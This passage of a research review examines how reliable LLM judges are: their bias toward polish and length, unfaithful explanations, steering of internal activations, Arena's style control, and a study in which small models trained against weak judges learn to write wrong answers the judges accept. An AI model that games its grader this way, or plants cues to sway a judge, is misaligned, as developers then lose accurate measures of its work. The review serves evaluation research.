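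ProofGrader's mistakes give more direct clues. Ma and colleagues examined 50 proofs for which at least two of its five runs gave scores that differed from the experts' by two points or more. ProofGrader sometimes gave high marks to a proof whose sections and lemmas (intermediate results) followed the marking scheme, even though the central claim was false. In other cases, it treated a fatal error as a missing justification. One proof relied on a quantity never being negative, but it was negative in simple examples.

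Marking aids helped o3 find the errors in such proofs. On a problem from the Putnam, a North American university competition, o3 without help called a proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points. With the solution and marking scheme, it found that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point. Among the 20 proofs on which o3's marks with and without help differed most, 80% had sophisticated presentation but a fundamental error. Because these proofs were selected for their large differences, the 80% doesn't show how often polish misleads o3 in general. The researchers also don't report how common polished but faulty proofs were in the whole set.

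### When judges are too strict

Judges can also be harsher than people. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) took 30 students' answers to an assignment question with five linked parts from a proof-based undergraduate computer science course. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini each marked every answer. The judge had the instructor's solution and the rubric.

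The graduate and undergraduate assistants chose the same rubric level for the quality of the solution 86.7% of the time. The judge agreed with the graduates 67.3% of the time and with the undergraduates 62.7% of the time. The gap was largest on the last part, where the assistants agreed with each other 93.3% of the time and the judge agreed with each group only 33.3% of the time.

When the judge and the assistants disagreed, the judge had often found a real mistake but penalized it more heavily than the assistants did. It also took off marks for skipped steps that the course allowed and for approaches that differed from the instructor's. The judge may have used the solution as a template, as seems to have happened in the physics marking study by Yeadon and colleagues. The assistants also made mistakes. When they disagreed with each other, it was often because one had missed an error.

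Other assistants from the course found the judge's comments useful. They ranked the judge's feedback first in 28 of 81 cases, more often than feedback from either kind of assistant or the option of writing their own. They valued its comments most on answers with major errors and found them too long on answers that were mostly correct.

This is good evidence that even an older, small model can find mistakes in proofs, but weaker evidence that such a judge ignores form. Students' proofs are usually less polished than those of language models, so a judge that rewarded polish might also mark students harshly. And if most of the students' proofs were good, inaccurate marking would mainly lower their marks.

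ProofGrader was too strict for similar reasons. It sometimes required justification for trivial steps or deducted points twice for the same flaw. One proof contained a failed attempt followed by a successful one. The experts graded only the final argument, but ProofGrader also deducted points for the failed attempt.

A judge that seems too strict may also have missed an error. Another QEDBench problem asked for a proof that two properties are together equivalent to a network having a unique lowest-weight set of connections. The statement is false. DeepSeek-V3 gave 0.75 to a solution that refuted it, taking off points because the solution hadn't proved what the question asked. But the solution also claimed that the second property alone is equivalent to uniqueness, and DeepSeek-V3 praised this as correct. When GPT-5 Pro made the same claim, an expert called it false and gave its solution 0.25.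 Gonzalez and colleagues present DeepSeek-V3's mark as a case of a judge penalizing the truth, but by the expert's standard the mark was too high.

### A legal exam

Legal writing poses a similar problem, since a judgment can follow the expected structure and still misapply the law. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik the exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions and a two-hour written part in which candidates analyze a case and write a judgment. The official examining committee marked the models' answers, and the researchers compared its marks with those of an LLM judge.

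The models did well enough on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part. The LLM judge's assessments often differed from the committee's. The models' weaknesses included invented information, incorrect citations of the law and poor legal argument. Such faults may be hard to see from form alone, because a reference to the wrong article looks as authoritative as one to the right article unless the reader knows the law or looks it up. The study covered only three models and one exam, so it is a small test of LLM judges in law.

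### What a machine-checked proof leaves to the judge

In mathematics, a program can do part of the judge's task. Someone writes the statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a proof checker tests whether every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. Fluent wording and familiar structure don't affect the result. The checker would reject the false proof about $K[x,y]$, because the writer would have to prove that $K[x,y]$ is a principal ideal domain, and no such proof exists.

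The checker can't determine whether the formal statement matches the question. Gonzalez and colleagues considered using Lean for their benchmark but chose human experts, partly because a model might prove a statement that is similar to the intended one but weaker or different. Suppose the question is to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Here are two possible formal statements, in which ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is":

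```lean
-- For every number N, there is a larger prime
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N ∧ Nat.Prime p

-- There is some number N with a larger prime
∃ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N ∧ Nat.Prime p
```

The first matches the question, but the second differs by one symbol and is trivial, because 3 is a prime larger than 2. A checker would accept a correct proof of either, so a person or a judge still has to compare the statement with the question. They must also check that the definitions have their usual meaning and that the writer hasn't added the conclusion as an axiom. These checks are much less work than checking a long proof, but a mistake in them can make the result irrelevant.

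The researchers also avoided Lean because models often failed to write formal proofs at this level. That matters much less now that models have become far better at it.

A model that translates a proof from ordinary language into Lean for marking may repair a gap along the way. The formal version would then pass even though the original argument was incomplete, so a successful check shows that the formal statement is true but not that the original proof was sound. A sound proof may also fail because the translation is faulty.

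A checker also rejects a proof with one missing step just as it rejects a page of nonsense, so it gives no partial credit. A human or an LLM judge still has to decide how much an incomplete proof is worth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst at this part of the task in RefGrader.

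## What judges' reasons and internal states show

LLM judges usually explain their verdicts, but an explanation such as "this answer is accurate" doesn't show whether the judge checked the answer or favored it on other grounds and then wrote a justification. For other evidence, researchers change something that shouldn't affect the verdict and check whether the verdict and the explanation change, or they examine the model's internal computation.

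A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't have influenced it. The explanation may still describe the internal factors that led to the verdict, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached invented labels to pairs of answers and asked six judges to pick the better answer and give a reason. In one test, they dated one answer 1950 and the other 2025, then swapped the dates. On 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was dated 2025. Its choice must therefore have depended on the date in at least 30 pairs, but none of its reasons mentioned the date. On 100 pairs of creative texts, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned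 the date either. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had also measured shifts in choices and mentions of the labels, and found the same pattern.

Two judges did mention the dates on factual questions, Gemma 3 27B in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 57%. Their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning the date didn't stop them from relying on it.

A date can be relevant to a factual answer, since an answer from 1950 may be obsolete, but a judge that decided because of the date should have said so. Still, the omission doesn't make the stated reason false. If two answers are about equally good, a label can determine the choice while the reason describes a real strength of the chosen answer.

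### A causal study of rationalization

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether judges adapt their explanations to irrelevant cues. In most of their experiments, one language model wrote two paraphrased summaries of the same document, so neither should win. Five small open judges compared 1,000 such pairs under five conditions:

- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** one label credits summary 1 to a language model, and another credits summary 2 to an older program that copies sentences from the document.
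- **Flip:** the same labels, swapped.
- **Placebo:** labels that sound credible but carry no information.
- **Reveal-after:** the judge decides with the swapped labels, then sees the original ones and may revise its verdict.

The researchers compared the verdicts across conditions. Where the verdict stayed the same, they also compared the explanations. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred summary 1 when it gave a verdict directly.

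| Judge | No labels | Summary 1 credited to a language model | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The labels clearly changed the verdicts, but the figures don't show that the judges responded to the labels' content. If the judges had favored the summary labeled as a language model's, swapping the labels should have moved them towards summary 2, yet all five still preferred summary 1 at least 75% of the time. Tapwal and colleagues describe this result as almost no label effect in their main text and as a strong one in their appendix.

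The evidence on explanations is also weaker than it looks. The researchers turned each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and measured the distance between two explanations as:

$$\delta = \frac{1-\cos}{2}$$

Here $\cos$ is the similarity of the two embeddings, from −1 to 1. Identical explanations have a distance of 0, and unrelated ones should have a distance near 0.5. The study reports average distances of 0.75 to 0.81 when labels changed but the verdict didn't. That would require a similarity of about −0.5 to −0.6, which is implausible for two explanations of the same choice. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. Either way, a reworded explanation may still give the same reasons.

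In a separate test that bears more directly on form, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text and checked how often the explanations echoed the padding, for example by praising the summary's detail. With the direct prompt, padding moved 4% to 11% of the verdicts towards the longer summary, and 30% to 55% of the explanations echoed the padding. Both ranges were higher with a prompt that listed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency as criteria, at 9% to 14% of verdicts and 48% to 70% of explanations. A judge can therefore praise a summary as detailed when the extra text adds nothing. But without the rate of such praise for unpadded summaries, it isn't clear how much of it the padding caused.

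Tapwal and colleagues reduced these effects by making the judge write notes with quotations for each criterion, score the summaries from those notes alone, and only then give a verdict. Padding then changed at most 2% of the verdicts. Without labels, this judge declared a tie in 82% to 94% of pairs, which was usually right, since two human annotators found ties in 94 and 92 of 100 pairs. But a judge that always declared a tie would be just as hard to sway, and Tapwal and colleagues don't report separately how well their method detects real differences.

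### Pushing a judge's internal state

Explanations are only part of a judge's output, so other researchers look inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers for each word or word fragment. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, used these numbers to study bias as follows:

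1. They took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, including GSM8K, GPQA and TruthfulQA, and had six models write 4,500 answers.
2. They gave each answer seven kinds of favorable cue and seven kinds of unfavorable cue. Four kinds were notes or labels about the answer's origin, reviewers, revision or author. The other three changed its length, tone or citations.
3. Seven judges scored all the versions from 1 to 10.
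4. For three open judges, the researchers recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the score.
5. They selected edited answers whose scores had moved by at least two points in the expected direction. They then calculated the direction that separated the activations of edited and plain answers.
6. They pushed the activations of plain answers along this direction, and those of edited answers back along it, and let the model finish its score.

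If $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push, the last step replaces $h$ with:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Unfavorable cues lowered every judge's average score, from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B, or 0.35 to 0.65 standard deviations. Favorable cues raised average scores by only 0.02 to 0.24 points, excluding two cues that lowered scores instead. Telling Llama-3.1-8B that most reviewers had liked an answer lowered the score it gave by 0.46 points. Tone barely changed this judge's scores, while shortening the answer lowered them by 0.60 points.

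The steering results below are for Llama-3.1-8B and show how many points the score distribution moved. The researchers chose the strength of each steering intervention so that at least 93% of outputs were still valid scores and the ranking of answers was preserved at least as well as under the text edit.

| Unfavorable cue | Cue added to the text | Push along its direction | Push along other cues' directions | Random push of equal strength |
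|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few reviewers liked the answer | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author from a disliked group | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Claims lack citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Nobody has reviewed the answer | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Pushing the other way partly restored the original scores, removing 45% to 54% of the gap for the three cues the researchers tested. They measured this on answers they had not used to find the direction.

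In the experiment, moving activations along these directions was enough to change the score. A random push of the same size did much less, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in general. But Xu and colleagues don't claim that the judge normally uses these directions to reach a biased score. Another cue's direction also worked far better than a random one, so the directions overlap with a general tendency to score lower. This overlap is partly a result of the method, which used only answers whose scores had changed. Pushes were strongest in the last two layers, where they act almost directly on the choice of score, but pushes at layers 7 and 15 still moved scores by 1.33 and 1.74 points for the note about reviewers.

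Steering can't show that correctness is absent from the judge's computation. Suppose a judge's score is:

$$s = 4 + 4c - 2b$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b$ is 1 if an unfavorable cue is present. The cue lowers the score of a correct answer from 8 to 6 and that of a wrong one from 4 to 2. The plain and edited versions are equally correct, so $c$ cancels when the researchers subtract one score from the other, leaving only the effect of the cue. They would find the same two-point effect if the judge ignored correctness. To test whether correctness matters, they would have to compare the scores of correct and wrong answers with the same cues.

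The judges may also have had little chance to check correctness. The study's formal description includes the question in the judge's input, but the published prompts contain only the answer. If the judges never saw the question, it is less surprising that they relied on notes about the answer.

### Information that doesn't reach the verdict

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained probes on 50 open judges to predict which answer people had labeled as better. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better, the judges' verdicts matched the labels 45.6% of the time, while the probes' predictions matched them 84.6% of the time. Much of this gain could come from length, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence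 of length and eight other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

So a judge's internal states can contain information about which answer follows the instruction even when the judge chooses the other one. On JudgeBench, where the labels depend on correctness, the probes scored 54.8%, barely above the verdicts' 54.5%. The judges mostly couldn't tell which answer was right, and their internal states don't seem to have contained better judgments that the probes could read. These averages cover open models, many of them weak, and don't apply to the strongest judges.

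Mukherjee and Sitaram also distinguish between what a probe can read, what can change the verdict and what the judge actually used. Their probes establish what can be read, and experiments that edited activations establish what can change the verdict, but neither establishes what the judge used. A probe learns from human labels, so it may use information that the judge ignored. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) also distinguishes whether a program is correct from whether the judge's verdict on it is correct, and trains a separate probe for each.

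### Reasoning before the verdict

Reasoning written before a verdict can influence it, unlike an explanation added afterwards. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared small Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. In one test, another model lengthened the wrong answer in RewardBench pairs with verifiable answers. Qwen3-4B's consistency was 73.86% with reasoning mode off and 83.48% with it on.

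This doesn't show that thinking specifically reduces a preference for length. Thinking also raised the model's average accuracy on ordinary RewardBench pairs from 79.1% to 89.7%, and a judge that identifies why an answer is wrong is less likely to change its verdict when that answer gets longer. Its verdicts were steadier with thinking than without it (93.8% compared with 89.2%) even when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter.

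Thinking helped most on reasoning questions, where it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1%. Giving the model a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised accuracy only to 85.7%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on difficult chat questions with or without thinking.

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compares different models instead of switching reasoning on and off. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before answering and DeepSeek-V3 doesn't. In one test, both models answered factual questions by choosing among ten options, which is closer to taking an exam than to judging an answer. The researchers then added a statement in which an authority endorsed a wrong option. The table shows accuracy in percent.

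| Subject | DeepSeek-V3, no endorsement | With endorsement | DeepSeek-R1, no endorsement | With endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 33 | 94 | 91 |
| Chemistry | 51 | 20 | 91 | 78 |
| History | 67 | 49 | 69 | 52 |
| Psychology | 78 | 66 | 82 | 70 |

R1 was much harder to mislead in mathematics and chemistry, where a model can often derive the answer by reasoning. In history and psychology, where the answer depends more on recall, the two models lost almost exactly the same amount of accuracy. A smaller model trained to imitate R1 showed no consistent advantage over the Llama model it was built from, but its results were erratic. Its accuracy on unedited mathematics questions was 37% in one test and 57% in another.

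R1 was easy to sway on pairs of answers labeled by preference. On one set, its accuracy fell from 73% to 37% when the prompt claimed that most people favored the worse answer. Wang and colleagues also found that inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers made the DeepSeek models choose the later one more often, which they call superficial reflection bias. Reasoning can't be the whole cause, because V3 responded similarly and doesn't reason before its verdict. The researchers suggest that the two models share training data in which a conclusion follows such phrases.

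The two studies are compatible, since both found that reasoning helped most when the judge could work out the answer. Jayarao and colleagues changed one setting in a small model and padded wrong answers that a judge could check. Wang and colleagues compared separate models, and the inserted phrase swayed them on preference questions, where there was often no answer to work out.

GPT-4.1's results in the study by Xu and colleagues fit this too. With strict instructions, unfavorable cues lowered its scores by 0.35 points when it reasoned first and 0.36 when it didn't. With lenient instructions, they lowered its scores by 0.86 points with reasoning and 0.75 without. Most of those cues were claims about reviewers, authors or origins, which the judge couldn't check by thinking longer. GPT-6 Astra was steady on RM-Bench, but nobody ran it there without reasoning, so that result doesn't show how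 much reasoning helps.

Reasoning can at least show that a cue influenced a judge. On one chemistry question, R1's reasoning reached the right answer, then abandoned it because of the cited authority's claim. In the test with dates, GPT-4o's short reasons showed no sign of the dates' influence.

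## What happens when leaderboards and training rely on judges

A judge's mistakes can put the wrong model first on a leaderboard. If the judge's scores are used in training, the model can learn to write more of the wrong answers that the judge accepts.

### Judge scores and tests with known answers

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked whether the models that LLM judges prefer also do better on tests with known answers. They studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4.

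HELM and LiveBench are two collections of tests with known answers, and their scores for eight leading models had a correlation of 0.94. Arena-Hard-Auto scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the human votes on Chatbot Arena, but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. These figures are imprecise because they rest on only eight models, and the usual 95% interval around 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9.

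The researchers also measured how scores changed during training. They started with versions of the open model Llama-3-8B trained on three different sets of example answers, then trained each further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They compared the judge's score with results on 19 existing benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following and safety. The table shows each score before and after the further training.

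| Example answers | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The judge's score rose by at least half in every case, while knowledge scores fell slightly. A developer who looked only at the judge's score would have seen a large improvement and missed the loss. The sizes of the changes aren't comparable, because the judge's score is a win rate against another model and the knowledge scores are based on accuracy. The judge may also have rewarded real improvements that the 19 benchmarks don't measure, such as clearer explanations.

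### How judges weighed their own criteria

Feuer and colleagues asked four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on five criteria. Across the models under test, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

The researchers conclude that judges give style and completeness more weight than the other criteria. But a judge may choose a winner for other reasons and then credit it with better style, which would produce the same near-perfect correlation. The correlation with correctness is also high, as one would expect if better models tend to lead on several criteria.

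Their editing experiment is better evidence. They altered all the answers of the highest-scoring small model in one of four ways and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Edit | Fall in the judge's score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact changed to be wrong | 13% |
| Answer compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The instructions listed both correctness and conciseness as criteria, yet compressing the answers lowered their scores nearly five times as much as making them wrong. The edits differ in extent, though, since sarcasm affects a whole answer and the factual edit changes one claim. An answer far ahead of its rival could also lose some credit for an error and still win. Feuer and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other benchmarks or judging setups.

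### People reward form too

The argument for Arena-Hard-Auto is that its results agree with the votes on Chatbot Arena. That agreement is weak evidence that it measures correctness if the voters themselves reward form. Crowd workers in Wu and Aji's study barely preferred correct answers to seriously wrong ones, and surface features alone predict about two thirds of the votes in MT-bench.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) presents an attempt by Chatbot Arena's founders to separate the two influences. The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength $\beta$ and predicts the vote from the difference:

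$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}(\beta_A - \beta_B)$$

Style control adds a term for each of four features of form: length, and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages.

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{j=1}^{4} \gamma_j z_j\Big) \qquad z_j = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{j,A} - f_{j,B}}{f_{j,A} + f_{j,B}}\right)$$

$f_{j,A}$ is the amount of feature $j$, such as length, in A's answer. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so 40 words against 20 counts as much as 600 against 300. Normalizing puts the four features on a common scale. The coefficient $\gamma_j$ measures how strongly feature $j$ predicts the votes and is the same for all models, unlike the length coefficient in the AlpacaEval correction. LMSYS estimated coefficients of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold.

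Suppose model A's strength is 0.2 below model B's, but A writes 600 words to B's 300 and uses more of all three kinds of formatting. The proportional difference in length is 300/900, or 0.33. If each of the four differences comes to one unit after normalizing, the calculation is:

1. The style terms add 0.249 + 0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019 = 0.323.
2. The total is −0.2 + 0.323 = 0.123, so A wins 53% of the votes.
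3. Without the style terms, the total is −0.2, so A would win 45% if the answers had the same form.

A ranking based on votes alone would put A first, but style control would put B first. Style control moved real models in the same way. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The leader, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first.

Length had by far the largest coefficient. One extra unit of length would give a model a 56% chance of beating an equally strong one, while one extra unit of all three kinds of formatting together would give it 52%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. But formatting still mattered for individual models. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS corrected for length alone, and to 8th when it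 corrected for formatting alone.

The equation already includes each model's strength, so the length coefficient doesn't arise just because better models write longer answers. But style control, like the AlpacaEval correction, can remove credit for substance as well as style. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step working, which makes an answer longer and can also make it more accurate.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard based on comparisons people make between answers while using a chatbot. The report found that these users also strongly preferred certain lengths and formatting, and the ranking corrects for both, as well as for loading time.

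### Arena's current method

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats in May 2026, and added two corrections to its ranking equation. One is for the advantage that an answer gets from appearing on the left. The other is for the advantage that a model gets when the earlier part of the conversation was written by a model from the same company.

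The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena went back to using the standard Bradley-Terry model by default for its search ranking, because style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat.

Style control can correct only for the features in the equation. If voters like cheerful answers and the equation has no term for cheerfulness, that preference will count towards a model's strength. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues therefore extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Developers also have a reason to find out what voters like. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that a Llama 4 model on the site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

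A judge trained on such votes can pick up the voters' preference for form. Arena introduced such a judge on July 30, 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. Its AutoEval system uses a reward model trained on millions of votes to rank a new model before enough people have voted on it. For models released after April 2026, when the reward model's training data ends, Arena reports a rank correlation above 0.98 between AutoEval's scores and those from human votes. The reward model predicts votes 8% to 10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

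These results show that AutoEval predicts what people will vote for, but not that it recognizes correct answers, because a reward model that had learned the voters' taste for long answers would also predict their votes better. AutoEval uses the same ranking method that is used for human votes, so style control can remove some of this effect from the final ranking, though not from the reward model itself.

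### Training a model against a judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026), Wang measured how far training can exploit a judge's mistakes, using two small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After training on 2,000 worked solutions to GSM8K school mathematics problems, the models solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems. Wang then trained them further against eight judges in 12 combinations, with two to four runs of each.

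At each of 150 to 250 training steps, the model wrote eight answers to each of eight problems. The judge saw the problem and one answer, but no reference, and had to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct. It gave no reasoning, and it stayed the same throughout training. The reward was:

$$r = \text{logistic}(aG + b) \qquad G = \text{logit}(\text{Yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{No})$$

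$G$ measures how strongly the judge favored "Yes" over "No". Wang set the constants $a$ and $b$ using answers from before training. The training method, called GRPO, then compares each reward with the average for the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{SD}(r)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely when its $A_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. Suppose seven answers to a problem get a reward of 0.5 and an eighth, which is wrong but convincing, gets 0.82. Only the wrong answer is above average, so the model learns to write more answers like it.

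To measure the judge's false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, Wang set a cutoff at which it initially accepted 80% of correct answers. The table's last column shows accuracy on the 200 test problems, and the two columns before it show the false acceptance rate during training. The table also gives the judge's initial AUC, the probability that it scored a correct answer above a wrong one.

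| Model in training | Judge | Judge's AUC | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Test accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 33% → 30% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 33% → 21% |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 33% → 11% |
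| 0.5B | OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 22% | 54% | 61% → 61% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.81 | 36% | 78% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.70 | 55% | 99% | 61% → 47% |
| 1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.70 | 54% | 91% | 61% → 44% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 56% | 98% | 61% → 43% |

No combination gained more than 4 percentage points in average accuracy at any point in training. Yet the judges accepted a growing share of the answers to the test problems in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded acceptance. With OLMo-2-1B as the judge, acceptance rose from 62% to 100% while the trained model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

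Wang found a similar rise in false acceptance on 324 problems that both models had always got wrong before training. This check matters because false acceptance could rise just because a model learns to solve the easier problems. Its remaining wrong answers would then be on harder ones, where the judge is more easily mistaken.

### Training on true answers

The lack of improvement might also have come from the training method. Wang therefore repeated the training with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. On 500 test problems, the 1.5B model gained 0.054, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.096. The 0.5B model gained 0.022, which could be due to chance.

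The judges caused the smaller model's collapse but not its failure to improve, since after 150 steps of training on true answers it still solved 32% of the original 200 problems. For the 1.5B model, training on true answers clearly worked better than training with the weaker judges. The advantage over the best judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is less certain, because the model ended at 65% with true answers and 61% with that judge, on a test with a standard error of about 3.4 points.

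Accuracy on the training problems was a misleading measure of progress. It rose at first in 11 of the 12 combinations, in one case from 51% to 74%. But the models chose their words partly at random during training, while in the test they always chose the most likely next word. Wang compared the two ways of answering in four of these combinations. The partly random answers improved, but the most likely ones showed no detectable improvement, which suggests that the models had mostly become more consistent in giving answers they already favored. Training on true answers had the same effect early on, so this pattern isn't a sign that a model is exploiting the judge.

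### Better judges were fooled less deeply

Judges differed in how many wrong answers they accepted at the start, so Wang measured how much of the remaining room for error each model came to exploit:

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

$F_0$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted at the start of training, and $F$ is the share it accepted later. The measure $h = (F - F_0)/(1 - F_0)$ is the increase in that share as a fraction of the largest possible increase. For the 0.5B model and Qwen2.5-7B, $h$ is (0.47 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16), or about 0.37. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between the judge's initial AUC and $h$ in steps 101 to 150 was −0.69, so $h$ tended to be lower for judges that were better at the start. The 95% interval, −0.94 to −0.14, is probably too narrow because the combinations share judges and models.

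AUC is an imperfect guide to how reliable a judge will remain when a model is trained against it. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B had nearly the same AUC, but $h$ reached 0.67 for the first and 0.85 for the second. Even Qwen2.5-7B, the best judge, ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers. Its initial false acceptance rate was measured on answers from before training, and was far lower than its rate on answers from a model being trained to get its answers accepted.

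Wang also asked whether the judge's lead over the model in training matters more than the judge's own ability. In one planned comparison, the 0.5B model had a judge about six times its size, and the 1.5B model had a better judge about five times its size. If the lead mattered more, $h$ should have taken at least as long to reach 0.5 with the first judge as with the second. It took about 26 steps with the first and 90 with the second. This suggests that the judge's own ability matters more, but 12 combinations are too few to separate the two effects statistically.

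### What the accepted answers looked like

In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B model correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28. It then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31, although the sum is 41. Qwen2.5-7B gave this answer a reward of 0.82 and accepted it.

Of 220 accepted answers that Wang examined, 127 used a wrong plan, such as one with a missing step, 54 had an arithmetic error, and 28 were based on a misreading of the problem. A few were correct or disputable. The wrong answers were mostly fluent, confident solutions without padding. In every combination but one, wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than those it rejected, and in the remaining one they were about as long.

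The models therefore didn't exploit a preference for length. The judges may have responded to the familiar look of a worked solution, or they may have missed errors regardless of presentation. The experiment didn't vary presentation separately, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that some judges accept answers with no content at all.

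### What small models can tell us about large ones

Wang's percentages don't apply to frontier models. The largest judge had 8 billion parameters and had to answer in one word. A current frontier judge that reasons first would probably notice that 5 + 8 + 28 isn't 31. Wang also left out a common safeguard, a penalty that keeps the model being trained close to its original behavior. The experiment covers only one kind of task, so it can't show how often judges fail on essays, code or research.

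The failure arises in the same way regardless of size. Training rewards high scores, so if a model can produce a kind of wrong answer that its judge accepts, such answers can become more common. Strong judges accept few wrong answers to school mathematics, but they accept more on tasks they can't solve themselves, and developers need judges most for those tasks.

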